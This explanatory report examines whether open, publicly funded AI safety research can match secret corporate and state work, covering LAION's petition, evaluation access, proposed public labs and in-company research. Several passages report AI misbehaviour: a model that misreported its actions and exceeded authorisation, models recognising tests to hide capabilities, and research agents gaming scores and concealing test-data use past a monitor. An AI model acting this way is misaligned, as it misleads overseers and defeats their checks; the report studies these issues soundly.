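# Can publicly funded, open AI safety research keep pace with secret corporate and state development?

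## What the question asks and where it comes from

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the ways AI systems can cause serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or behaviour their makers did not intend. Companies build most of the world's most capable systems, states build some, and both disclose little about them. Researchers at universities, public institutes and non-profits often have to study systems they did not build and whose inner workings they cannot examine. On 29 March 2023 the German non-profit LAION petitioned governments to change this with public money. The question of whether publicly funded, open safety research can keep pace with secret development goes back to that petition in nearly this form.

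### The petition of March 2023

*Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international, publicly funded supercomputing facility modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The petition came from LAION (the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), which dates from 2021 and is best known for LAION-5B, a collection of links to images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It was a reply to an open letter, published the same month, that called for a pause in AI development. The facility would have at least 100,000 accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do the arithmetic AI models need. Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. Researchers could work there on models of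 the class of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The models would be open to everyone, and the training data would be open to researchers.

The facility would also have safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those used for dangerous microbes. Experts would do high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions, and would design countermeasures to developments that most scientists expect to do serious damage. The results would be shared with the research community and the public. Schuhmann and colleagues did not say what a laboratory should do with a result that would help an attacker, a difficult case for any institution that promises both containment and openness.

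Jenia Jitsev, a founder of LAION, leads a research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, which has a machine with about 4,000 GPUs. Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, reported Jitsev's view that even such machines were too small compared with those of the large industrial laboratories. The petition asked for twenty-five times as many chips. Christoph Schuhmann, a computer science teacher and another founder, put the price at $1 billion to $5 billion in an interview with Smith (2023) for *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*. He said governments should help people "keep pace with and mitigate risks" because legislating a slowdown was a lost battle. He worried less about an AI "breaking out" than about upheaval at work and the power of a few large companies, so safety was one of several aims of the petition.

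Set out as premises and a conclusion, LAION's argument against a slowdown is roughly this:

1. Companies and states will go on developing advanced AI even if governments decide to slow it down.
2. They will do so "in the dark", where nobody outside can examine the work.
3. Outside researchers need advanced models and computing power of their own to examine such systems for danger, and a slowdown would deny them both.
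4. So a slowdown would leave the danger in place and take away the means of checking it. Governments should build up public, open research instead.

LAION wrote on its own site that companies and states "will" advance in secret, but in the version that people signed, it wrote only that a slowdown "could" encourage them to. The weaker wording leaves open how likely this is, and LAION gave no estimate. In support, Schuhmann told Smith that OpenAI would continue its research even if it could not release the results as a product, and that inspectors would struggle to stop it. That may be right, but the argument would not apply to a slowdown that governments could enforce on companies and that exempted safety researchers.

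LAION's argument also depends on the unstated assumption that what researchers learn from an open model holds for the secret one. LAION hoped to rebuild GPT-4 in the open, but OpenAI had withheld the model's size, architecture and training data. Jitsev told Hahn that, apart from one likely design feature, everything people said about how it was built was speculation. A copy based on guesses might perform as well as GPT-4 but lack the very flaw that researchers needed to find in GPT-4. Secret developers also have an advantage because they can read whatever open researchers publish without revealing their own work.

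LAION's petition collected 3,627 signatures, short of the 10,000 it was aiming for according to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*. The hosting platform's record, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), is not quite clear about what happened next. According to one line, the petitioner never submitted the petition, but the progress bar gives 1 June 2023 as the date of submission, almost four weeks before the collection of signatures closed, and ends with the word "failed". The page records no answer from the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia, to whom LAION had addressed the petition.

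After the petition, LAION again asked for public computing facilities in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, its response to the EU's draft AI Act. This time it had the support of the research network ELLIS, the German AI Association (which represents more than 400 companies) and about two dozen academics. Two of those academics, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, were still arguing for a single European research centre in February 2026, in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* opens with a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does.

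### How a model comes about, and how outsiders examine it

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, inspect and alter the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes how developers build a model in stages. They first gather and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training they feed this to the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, a range that includes LAION's 100,000. Post-training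 then refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally the developers build a product around it, with a chat window, filters against harmful content, and perhaps access to the web. Every stage uses computing power, or compute, as does each later use of the model. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

What outsiders can do with a model depends on how its developer releases it. If the developer publishes the weights (an open-weight model), anyone with enough hardware can examine the model's inner workings. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so researchers can trace a behaviour back to what the model learned from. Most companies with the strongest models keep the weights private and let customers send questions through a website or a programming interface. A company can also use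 a model only internally, in which case outsiders may not know it exists. This is called internal deployment, and it is the closest practice to LAION's "in the dark".

Researchers examine models in two main ways. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. It is hard because, as Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* explains, models learn from data and no programmer designs their inner workings, so even the people who made a model cannot simply read off why it gave an answer.

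Both kinds of work depend on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning steps it writes down before it answers.
- With grey-box access, the tester also gets some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to the words it might produce next.
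- With white-box access, the tester can inspect the model's full internal activity and retrain it.

The difference between black-box and white-box access matters most when a test finds no dangerous capability. Suppose a model refuses every hacking task. A tester with black-box access to the public version cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or has learned to decline. A tester with white-box access can train the refusals away and try again. A company can also help testers check this without handing over the weights, by giving them access to a version that does not refuse. Charnock and colleagues add that testers need information and time as well as access. Apollo, an outside evaluation group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish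 tests from real use more often, which makes evaluations harder to trust because a dangerous capability may stay hidden until after release.

### Who pays, and who may see the results

In its petition, LAION combined public funding and openness into one demand, but research can have either without the other. A government can keep the results of research it funds secret, and a company can pay for research and publish it online.

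One example of public funding with open results is the $9 million grant that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets researchers look at the internal computations of large models. Public support also produces findings that anyone can read about. *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF's review of a national programme that gives researchers computing resources, describes a team whose tests showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into slipping malicious code into software that looks normal.

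The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI for the US government, is also publicly funded. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The announcement does not include any of the evaluation results.

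Companies are just as mixed in what they disclose. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a system card, a document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and the public learned of those tests mainly through the press. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what its users had authorised. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the first press report did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor.

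| Who pays | Anyone may see the results | Few may see the results |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The National Deep Inference Fabric, on a US government grant | CAISI's tests of unreleased models |
| A company | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The line between open and secret work is less clear than the columns suggest. Companies publish system cards but choose what to include in them, and OpenAI disclosed a little about Astra in interviews.

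Non-profits funded by charity fit neither row. LAION itself asks the public for donations, for example in GoFundMe's *Democratize Artificial Intelligence*, though its researchers have also trained models on a German state supercomputer and published them. EleutherAI, a non-profit that began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server, has released its own models, including GPT-J. Such groups can be as open as any university and need not answer to an AI company, but no parliament approves their budgets, and their work depends on what donors choose to support. This report counts their research as open when they publish it, and as charity-funded, separate from the publicly funded research that LAION wanted.

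### Three measures of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" could mean building models as strong as the companies' own, which is partly what LAION meant. For safety research, it is more useful to ask whether outsiders can examine the systems that matter while decisions about them are still open. Three measures cover most of this.

Lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when outside researchers can study it. A developer may have a working model months before release, so counting from the release date understates the lag. How much lag is tolerable depends on the decision. A result that comes three months after release is too late to stop the release but may be early enough to shape a law. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so governments that act early may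 lock in the wrong remedy, and waiting may leave people exposed.

Coverage is the share of important systems that outsiders can study in the depth their research question requires. If a university can query ten chatbots but cannot inspect the internals of any of them, it has decent coverage for a study of harmful answers but none for interpretability research.

Research has an effect if its findings change what someone does, such as leading a developer to delay a model or repair a safeguard, or a regulator to write a rule. Effect is the hardest of the three to establish because companies rarely have to explain why they changed course.

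Research can do well on one of these and badly on another. Imagine an academic who wants to know why models misreport their own actions. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) offers remote access to the internals of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. If the platform has a new open-weight model running within a week, her lag for that model, counted from its release, is at most a week. Her coverage is still poor, because she has no access to GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that misreported its actions in September 2026. Her effect is uncertain, because OpenAI might adopt a detection method she worked out on Llama or never read her paper. OpenAI's own tests had the largest effect that a safety finding can have on a release, but outsiders could not check them.

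## The case for publicly funded, open research

Companies already pay for safety research and publish some of it. Supporters of public funding argue that companies will always produce too little of it, that company researchers are not free to publish whatever they find, and that nobody can check a finding about a model that only its owner can run. These supporters disagree about how much a public laboratory should publish.

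### Why companies would produce too little

A public good, such as the eradication of a disease, is something people can use without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. Published safety research is also a public good. A method for catching models that misreport their actions works as well for the tenth company that adopts it as for the first, and anyone can read about it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that a company doing this work bears the whole cost, while part of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public, so it has a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

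Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies build advanced models and that a study to produce such a method costs $10 million. The method would save each company $4 million in accidents and lawsuits and prevent another $20 million of harm to everyone else, for a total benefit of $40 million. Yet a company that paid for the study alone would spend $10 million to save $4 million, while its four competitors would each save $4 million for free. All five would come out ahead if they split the bill at $2 million each, but each would gain more by letting the other four pay. If a government paid for the study and published the method, society would get the full $40 million benefit.

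Suppose a study costs c, saves each of n companies b, and is worth B to everyone else. A company acting alone will pay for the study only if b is at least c, but the study is worth doing whenever nb + B is greater than c. Public money therefore makes a difference to studies where b < c < nb + B.

Some safety research falls outside that range. If one company in the example had so many customers that the method saved it $12 million, that company would pay for the whole study. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others contribute. They have powerful states in mind, but the idea also fits large companies and probably explains some of the safety work they fund now. Private sponsors are most likely to fund work that also improves a product. For example, training a model to follow instructions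 more reliably makes it safer and helps it sell. Such work is also awkward to publish, because it can make other people's models more capable. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for research that doesn't lead to a product, such as a comparison of how well different companies' safeguards hold up.

The argument also depends on publication. If the company that paid for the study kept the method secret, its competitors couldn't use it, and the public would be safer only from that company's models. The method would then be what economists call a club good, which many can use at once but whose owner can exclude others. Secret government research is also a club good, so much of the problem remains if publicly funded research isn't published.

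Governments, like companies, may wait for others to pay for research, because a finding that one country funds and publishes helps all the others. This is the economic argument for pooling money, as European states do at CERN.

### Independence and replication

A company's safety researcher who finds that the flagship model deceives its users has to persuade an employer who will lose money by agreeing, whereas a university researcher would benefit from publishing the same finding. Partly because of this conflict of interest, Yoshua Bengio wanted non-profit laboratories to do the work in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, the method behind today's models. He gives the example of an AI that cannot act on its own. It would be safer than one that can, but it would have far fewer commercial uses, and investors expect a company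 to pursue as many commercial uses as it can.

Companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, against its obvious commercial interest. But outsiders cannot tell how often a company overrides a bad result, because it can keep both the result and the decision secret.

Public funding brings its own pressures. Bengio expects governments to be tempted to use advanced AI for military or economic dominance, or against domestic political opponents. He proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together so that they can agree to rule out such uses. *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a case for a public alternative published on Schneier on Security, argues that charities are no safer as funders, since donors are fickle and OpenAI itself began as a non-profit. Independence seems to depend less on the kind of funder than on whether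 any one funder can punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing its money.

To replicate an experiment on a model, a second team needs the same model, and a company can change or withdraw a closed one at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave less than a week's notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in many published studies. A team that has downloaded a model's weights can run the same test years later and confirm that a behaviour exists. To find out where the behaviour came from, researchers also need the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish.

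### What a fully open model lets researchers trace

A few AI developers publish how they trained their models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has released the weights, training data and code for a series of models called Olmo. Olmo 3, from November 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the individual weights in a model). Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer, using text in more than a thousand languages, and published the training code and the means of reconstructing the data.

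Suppose a model gives a user a wrong and dangerous instruction for mixing cleaning products. With an open-weight model, a researcher can look for the internal activity that goes with the answer and try to suppress it. With Olmo, she can also search the training text for the source. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace finds the longer passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training text and shows the documents they come from. A match proves that the model's training data included the text, but not that the text caused the answer. To test whether it did, she can remove those documents, train a small model on the rest, and see whether the mistake goes away.

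Ai2 and the Swiss team also published copies of the weights that they saved at intervals during training, so researchers can find the stage at which a behaviour first appears. With fully open models, researchers can also check whether the questions in a safety test were in the training data. If they were, a good score may mean only that the model had seen the answers. When an open-weight model's training data is secret, researchers can suspect this but rarely prove it.

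The drawback of Olmo and Apertus is that they are much smaller than the largest open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and well behind the strongest closed ones. If a behaviour appears only in highly capable models, researchers cannot trace its origins in these two.

### Three designs for a public institution

Larger public models would need larger institutions. Bengio proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, developed the idea of a "CERN for AI" in a 2024 report, then planned its organisation in *Building CERN for AI*. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called for a "public option" in the United States, in which the government would build AI models as an alternative to those of private companies.

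| | Bengio's network | CERN for AI | Public option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Mostly governments | The EU, member countries and private partners, with income from licences and from renting out computing power | The US government |
| Budget | No figure | €30–35 billion over three years | No figure for the programme; more than $100 million for one training run |
| Governance | Independent non-profit laboratories under a multilateral umbrella body | A board of political representatives of the member countries, with two expert advisory boards | Federal agencies, under political oversight |
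| Openness | Laboratories share with one another and keep defensive methods and advances in capability confidential | Open at first, with more restrictions as models become more dangerous | Models for anyone to reuse |

Bengio's network is the most closed of the three. He wants it to build defensive AI systems that can counter "rogue" ones, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them to. Its laboratories would not publish their defensive methods in the usual academic way, because an attacker or a rogue AI with internet access could read the papers and design a way around the defences. They would also keep secret anything that made AI more capable. Universities and companies would receive safe and useful applications, in medicine for example, and all countries would probably receive some of the safety methods.

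So Bengio keeps the independence of public research but gives up most replication by outsiders. In economists' terms, his laboratories' methods would be a club good. The protection they provided might still be a public good, as national defence is, because it would reach people who never learned how it worked. That reading also fits his later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), which asked societies to manage transformative AI as a global public good because its dangers are global. But taxpayers would have to trust the laboratories' own account of how well the defences worked, much as customers of a secretive company do now.

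Under the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 plan, a research institution would release its first models openly. Once a model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the institution would license the weights only to qualified firms. If the security risk became extreme, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model through its own service. Interpretability research could take place in an open lower tier, while a unit in a secured upper tier would assess dangerous capabilities. Secrecy is meant to be the exception, and staff who hid information without a clear security reason could have their programme shut down.

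Under this plan, outside scientists would lose access to the weights when a model became dangerous, which is when independent review would be most useful. The institution's own staff could keep studying the model, but the institution would by then be earning money from licences and services, giving it a milder version of the conflict of interest that a public laboratory was supposed to avoid.

The two designs also differ on how many laboratories there should be. Bengio wants several, because a single one could make a disastrous mistake or fall under the control of a government that had stopped being democratic. If the laboratories had shared their progress, the others would have similarly capable systems to counter a rogue one. The Centre for Future Generations wants one hub for researchers and at most five computing sites, because experts are scarce and the chips in a large training run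 have to exchange data at high speed. It budgeted about €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which hold two AI chips each. That is 400,000 chips, four times as many as LAION asked for. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. Bengio gave no budget, but several laboratories of that size would cost several times as much.

Safety is only part of the case for a public option in the essay on Schneier on Security, which gives at least as much weight to privacy, underpaid workers, carbon emissions and the power of a few companies. Its most useful point for safety research is that if the government instead licensed or bought models from private companies, which would be cheaper, the public would have no detailed view of how those models worked or how the companies had trained them. The essay concedes that a public programme might be slower and produce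 worse models, but accepts this in return for broader access. That may be a fair trade for someone who wants a better chatbot for small businesses, but a safety researcher loses more, since a weaker model is a poorer guide to what the strongest ones do.

### What governments had taken up by late 2026

Switzerland came closest to the public option when its public institutions built Apertus. In the United States, the National Science Foundation agreed in 2025 to put $75 million towards Ai2's open models, alongside $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 is a non-profit, so this falls short of the federally directed programme Schneier had in mind. Bengio's proposed network does not exist, but in 2025 he founded LawZero, a single non-profit laboratory initially funded by charitable donations.

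The EU has adopted the name "CERN for AI" but only part of the design. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and presented it as a way for all European scientists and companies to develop very large models, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. The closest part to LAION's supercomputing facility is a set of large computing centres called AI gigafactories. The Commission invited bids for up to seven of them by 12 November 2026, expected to choose the winners by early 2027, and expected construction to start later that year, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Businesses, universities and public authorities would share the machines. ITPro's description of the call doesn't mention any computing time reserved for safety research.

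In November 2025 the Commission also launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing power, data and grants across countries and has no central laboratory. InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025) puts the pilot's budget at €107 million, about a third of one per cent of the cost of the CERN for AI. Most of the aims it lists involve using AI in other sciences, for example to improve cancer treatment or earthquake forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations had hoped that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of the Centre's own plan. By October 2026 the Commission was asking companies and foundations to add resources, and The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* names Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among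 the first to pledge. Scientists will welcome the tools, but researchers who rely on Google DeepMind's models will find it harder to publish unwelcome results about those models.

Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argued that none of this amounted to a CERN. They saw the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and the science programme as largely a bundle of grant competitions. The real CERN rests on a treaty between governments, which secures its funding for decades. It takes only public money, so that private interests cannot steer it, and it brings people and equipment together in one place.

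They were writing before 2 December 2026, when France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which comes nearer to what they wanted. A consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory with its own researchers. The seven countries put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that €800 million of this is to come from private partners over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. One of these partners, AMD, sells chips to AI companies, including OpenAI. The countries themselves were considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running day and night, or roughly a ninth of the number in LAION's petition.

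The founders say they want open science, but they have not decided which licences the laboratory will use to publish its results and models. Libnanews notes that they also hope the research will lead to new companies. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) describes the seven-country collaboration as a way to foster start-ups and does not mention open science. The planned research covers models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science. Neither Libnanews nor Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* lists safety among the themes, although the laboratory's future director will choose the first programmes, and operations are not due to start until 2027.

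A different EU project may matter more for safety research. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The consortium won up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for one year. If it succeeds and also publishes its training data, researchers will be able to trace the behaviour of a model more than five times the size of Apertus back to that data. But *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral) points out that the EU has no fallback if the consortium fails to deliver.

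### The Human Genome Project as a precedent

Public, open science has kept up with a private competitor before. In 1990 the US government began the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The British charity Wellcome Trust became another large funder. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's leaders agreed that laboratories should put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours if possible, without waiting to write a paper or apply for a patent. Two years later the biologist Craig Venter founded Celera Genomics, which planned to sell access to its data. He promised to sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public budget. The public project brought its own timetable forward, and on 26 June 2000 US President Bill Clinton announced both teams' first drafts together.

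The daily release of data also helped the competitor, Celera, which combined the public sequence with its own. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled its draft without the public data, though Celera's scientists disputed this. Either way, the public project kept pace while giving its results to a company that did not reciprocate. LAION's open researchers would be in the same position with secret developers.

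The economist Heidi Williams estimated in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that Celera's restrictions on its gene data reduced later research and diagnostic testing by about 20 to 30 per cent. Celera let academics view the data for free but limited how much they could download, forbade them to pass it on, and required companies to buy a licence. The restrictions on a gene lasted only until the public project had sequenced it too, which took about two years at most. Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had been public from the start, counting the scientific papers that linked each gene to a trait or disease and the diagnostic tests that used it. Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting to researchers, she also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public.

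Her result does not hold for every kind of ownership. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), a later study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams, found that gene patents had no measurable effect on later research, on average. One possible reason is that patent holders have to publish what they claim, whereas Celera's contracts limited who could see and share the data. If so, the finding supports the case for openness, since most AI companies restrict outsiders far more than Celera did. But Williams could count papers and tests, while nobody has a comparable figure for safety research on AI models or knows how much of the missing work would have prevented any harm.

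The comparison fails on access, which matters most for secret AI. Both teams could sequence the same genome, so when Celera restricted access to a gene, the public project could sequence it using DNA from its own donors. A public laboratory, however well funded, would need OpenAI's permission to examine GPT-6.1 Astra, and a model it trained itself might not share Astra's flaws. The genome also stayed the same for the 13 years that the public project took, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. And the public project had about ten times the money that Venter said he needed, while even the €30–35 billion CERN for AI would have faced companies with larger budgets.

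## The case for research with privileged access, in companies and state institutes

People who favour privileged access want safety researchers to work where the newest models are. They expect some hazards to appear only in the most capable models, often months before release, while the developer is still training them or using them internally. Researchers who wait for the public version would then find these hazards too late, and those who study a weaker open model might never see them.

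Researchers with privileged access could work for an AI company, for a government institute that tests its models, or for an outside organisation with desks in the company's offices. In each case, someone other than the researcher has a say in what the public learns. Supporters accept this confidentiality as a condition of access.

### Safety research inside the companies

The best-known argument for doing this work in a company is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave safety research on the most advanced models as a major reason for its existence. It granted that such research could in principle use only small models, but thought large models differed in kind, with abilities that can appear suddenly as size increases. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods don't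 work on weak models at all. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge it. Researchers also need to know whether a method that works at one size still works at the next. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on large models could provide convincing evidence.

Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, because building the advanced models that the research needs may hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. To limit this risk, the company generally did not publish work that made models more capable. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering any version to the public. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

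That restraint was hard to maintain, because a company has to sell competitive products to pay for its next model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that they would release only second-best models. The company later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. An impression is weaker than a written commitment, and Anthropic's leaders might dispute the account. Either way, a company that builds frontier models to study them also raises the standard its competitors have to meet.

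### Safety research by AI agents

Companies can now use their own models to do part of their safety research, which gives them another reason to do it in-house. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave alignment research to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves, and alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make models do what their makers and users intend. The agents had to correct ten faults in small open-weight models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

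For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any score. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

The score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result of 1 that the training had closed:

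closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of its gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of each fault's three to five tests with a geometric mean, multiplying the n results together and taking the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one test and none on another, its geometric mean is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 45%. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

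The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The transfer to larger models is only weak evidence against the claim that safety research needs the largest ones, because a model several times the size of a very small one is still far from the frontier.

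Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Every score includes some luck, so the highest will usually overstate how good the method is.

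Anthropic's choice of figures also affects how large the agents' advantage looks. For deception, its chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best of those six at only 20%. The version of the study on Anthropic's own site also has a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

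Even with these reservations, cheap agents that can test hundreds of ideas would let a laboratory do more safety research. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the GPUs. A university could afford that. It could also repeat much of the experiment, because the target models are downloadable and Chen and colleagues released their code.

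A university could not repeat the test that Anthropic ran on one of its own models. The company used agents built on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours the agents closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that the company released. If this result holds up, a company could find and repair a fault during training, before outsiders knew that the model existed.

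Companies also get the strongest agents first. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, looked into this during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A few months earlier, they had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the figures cover all kinds of work. But if the ratio held for safety research, an outside group limited to the older model would need twice as many researchers as the company to do the same amount of work, and more each time the company moved to a new internal model.

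Faster research helps only if the results are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains serious, unnoticed errors, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. In its summary of the paper, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives several reasons to expect this more from agents than from people. Training rewards agents for work that passes review, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Those mistakes may not resemble human ones. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so having one check another's work achieves less than it seems to.

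Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults that public tests can already measure. Even so, they found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of test data. The monitor that caught them was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed other cheating. There is no good test yet for harder questions, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested. On those questions, a company's agents could increase its confidence faster than they improve safety, and the company would then need outside reviewers more.

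### How commercial interests affect company research

A company can also move its chips to other work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned and complained publicly that it had struggled for computing power. While the team existed, OpenAI published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping its promise.

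Commercial interests can also influence what researchers study. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters in everyday use, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion and made-up answers. The companies concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Research on bias now came only from the universities.

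Companies' reluctance to find fault with products they are selling may not explain the 4%, since the universities had no such products and reached only 6%. The universities' figure is more likely low because companies keep the necessary data to themselves. A researcher who wants to know how a chatbot affects people in distress needs records of real conversations, and Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies have them. Strauss and colleagues also counted only what the companies published, so the figures leave out any research the companies kept secret. The percentages are approximate because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts.

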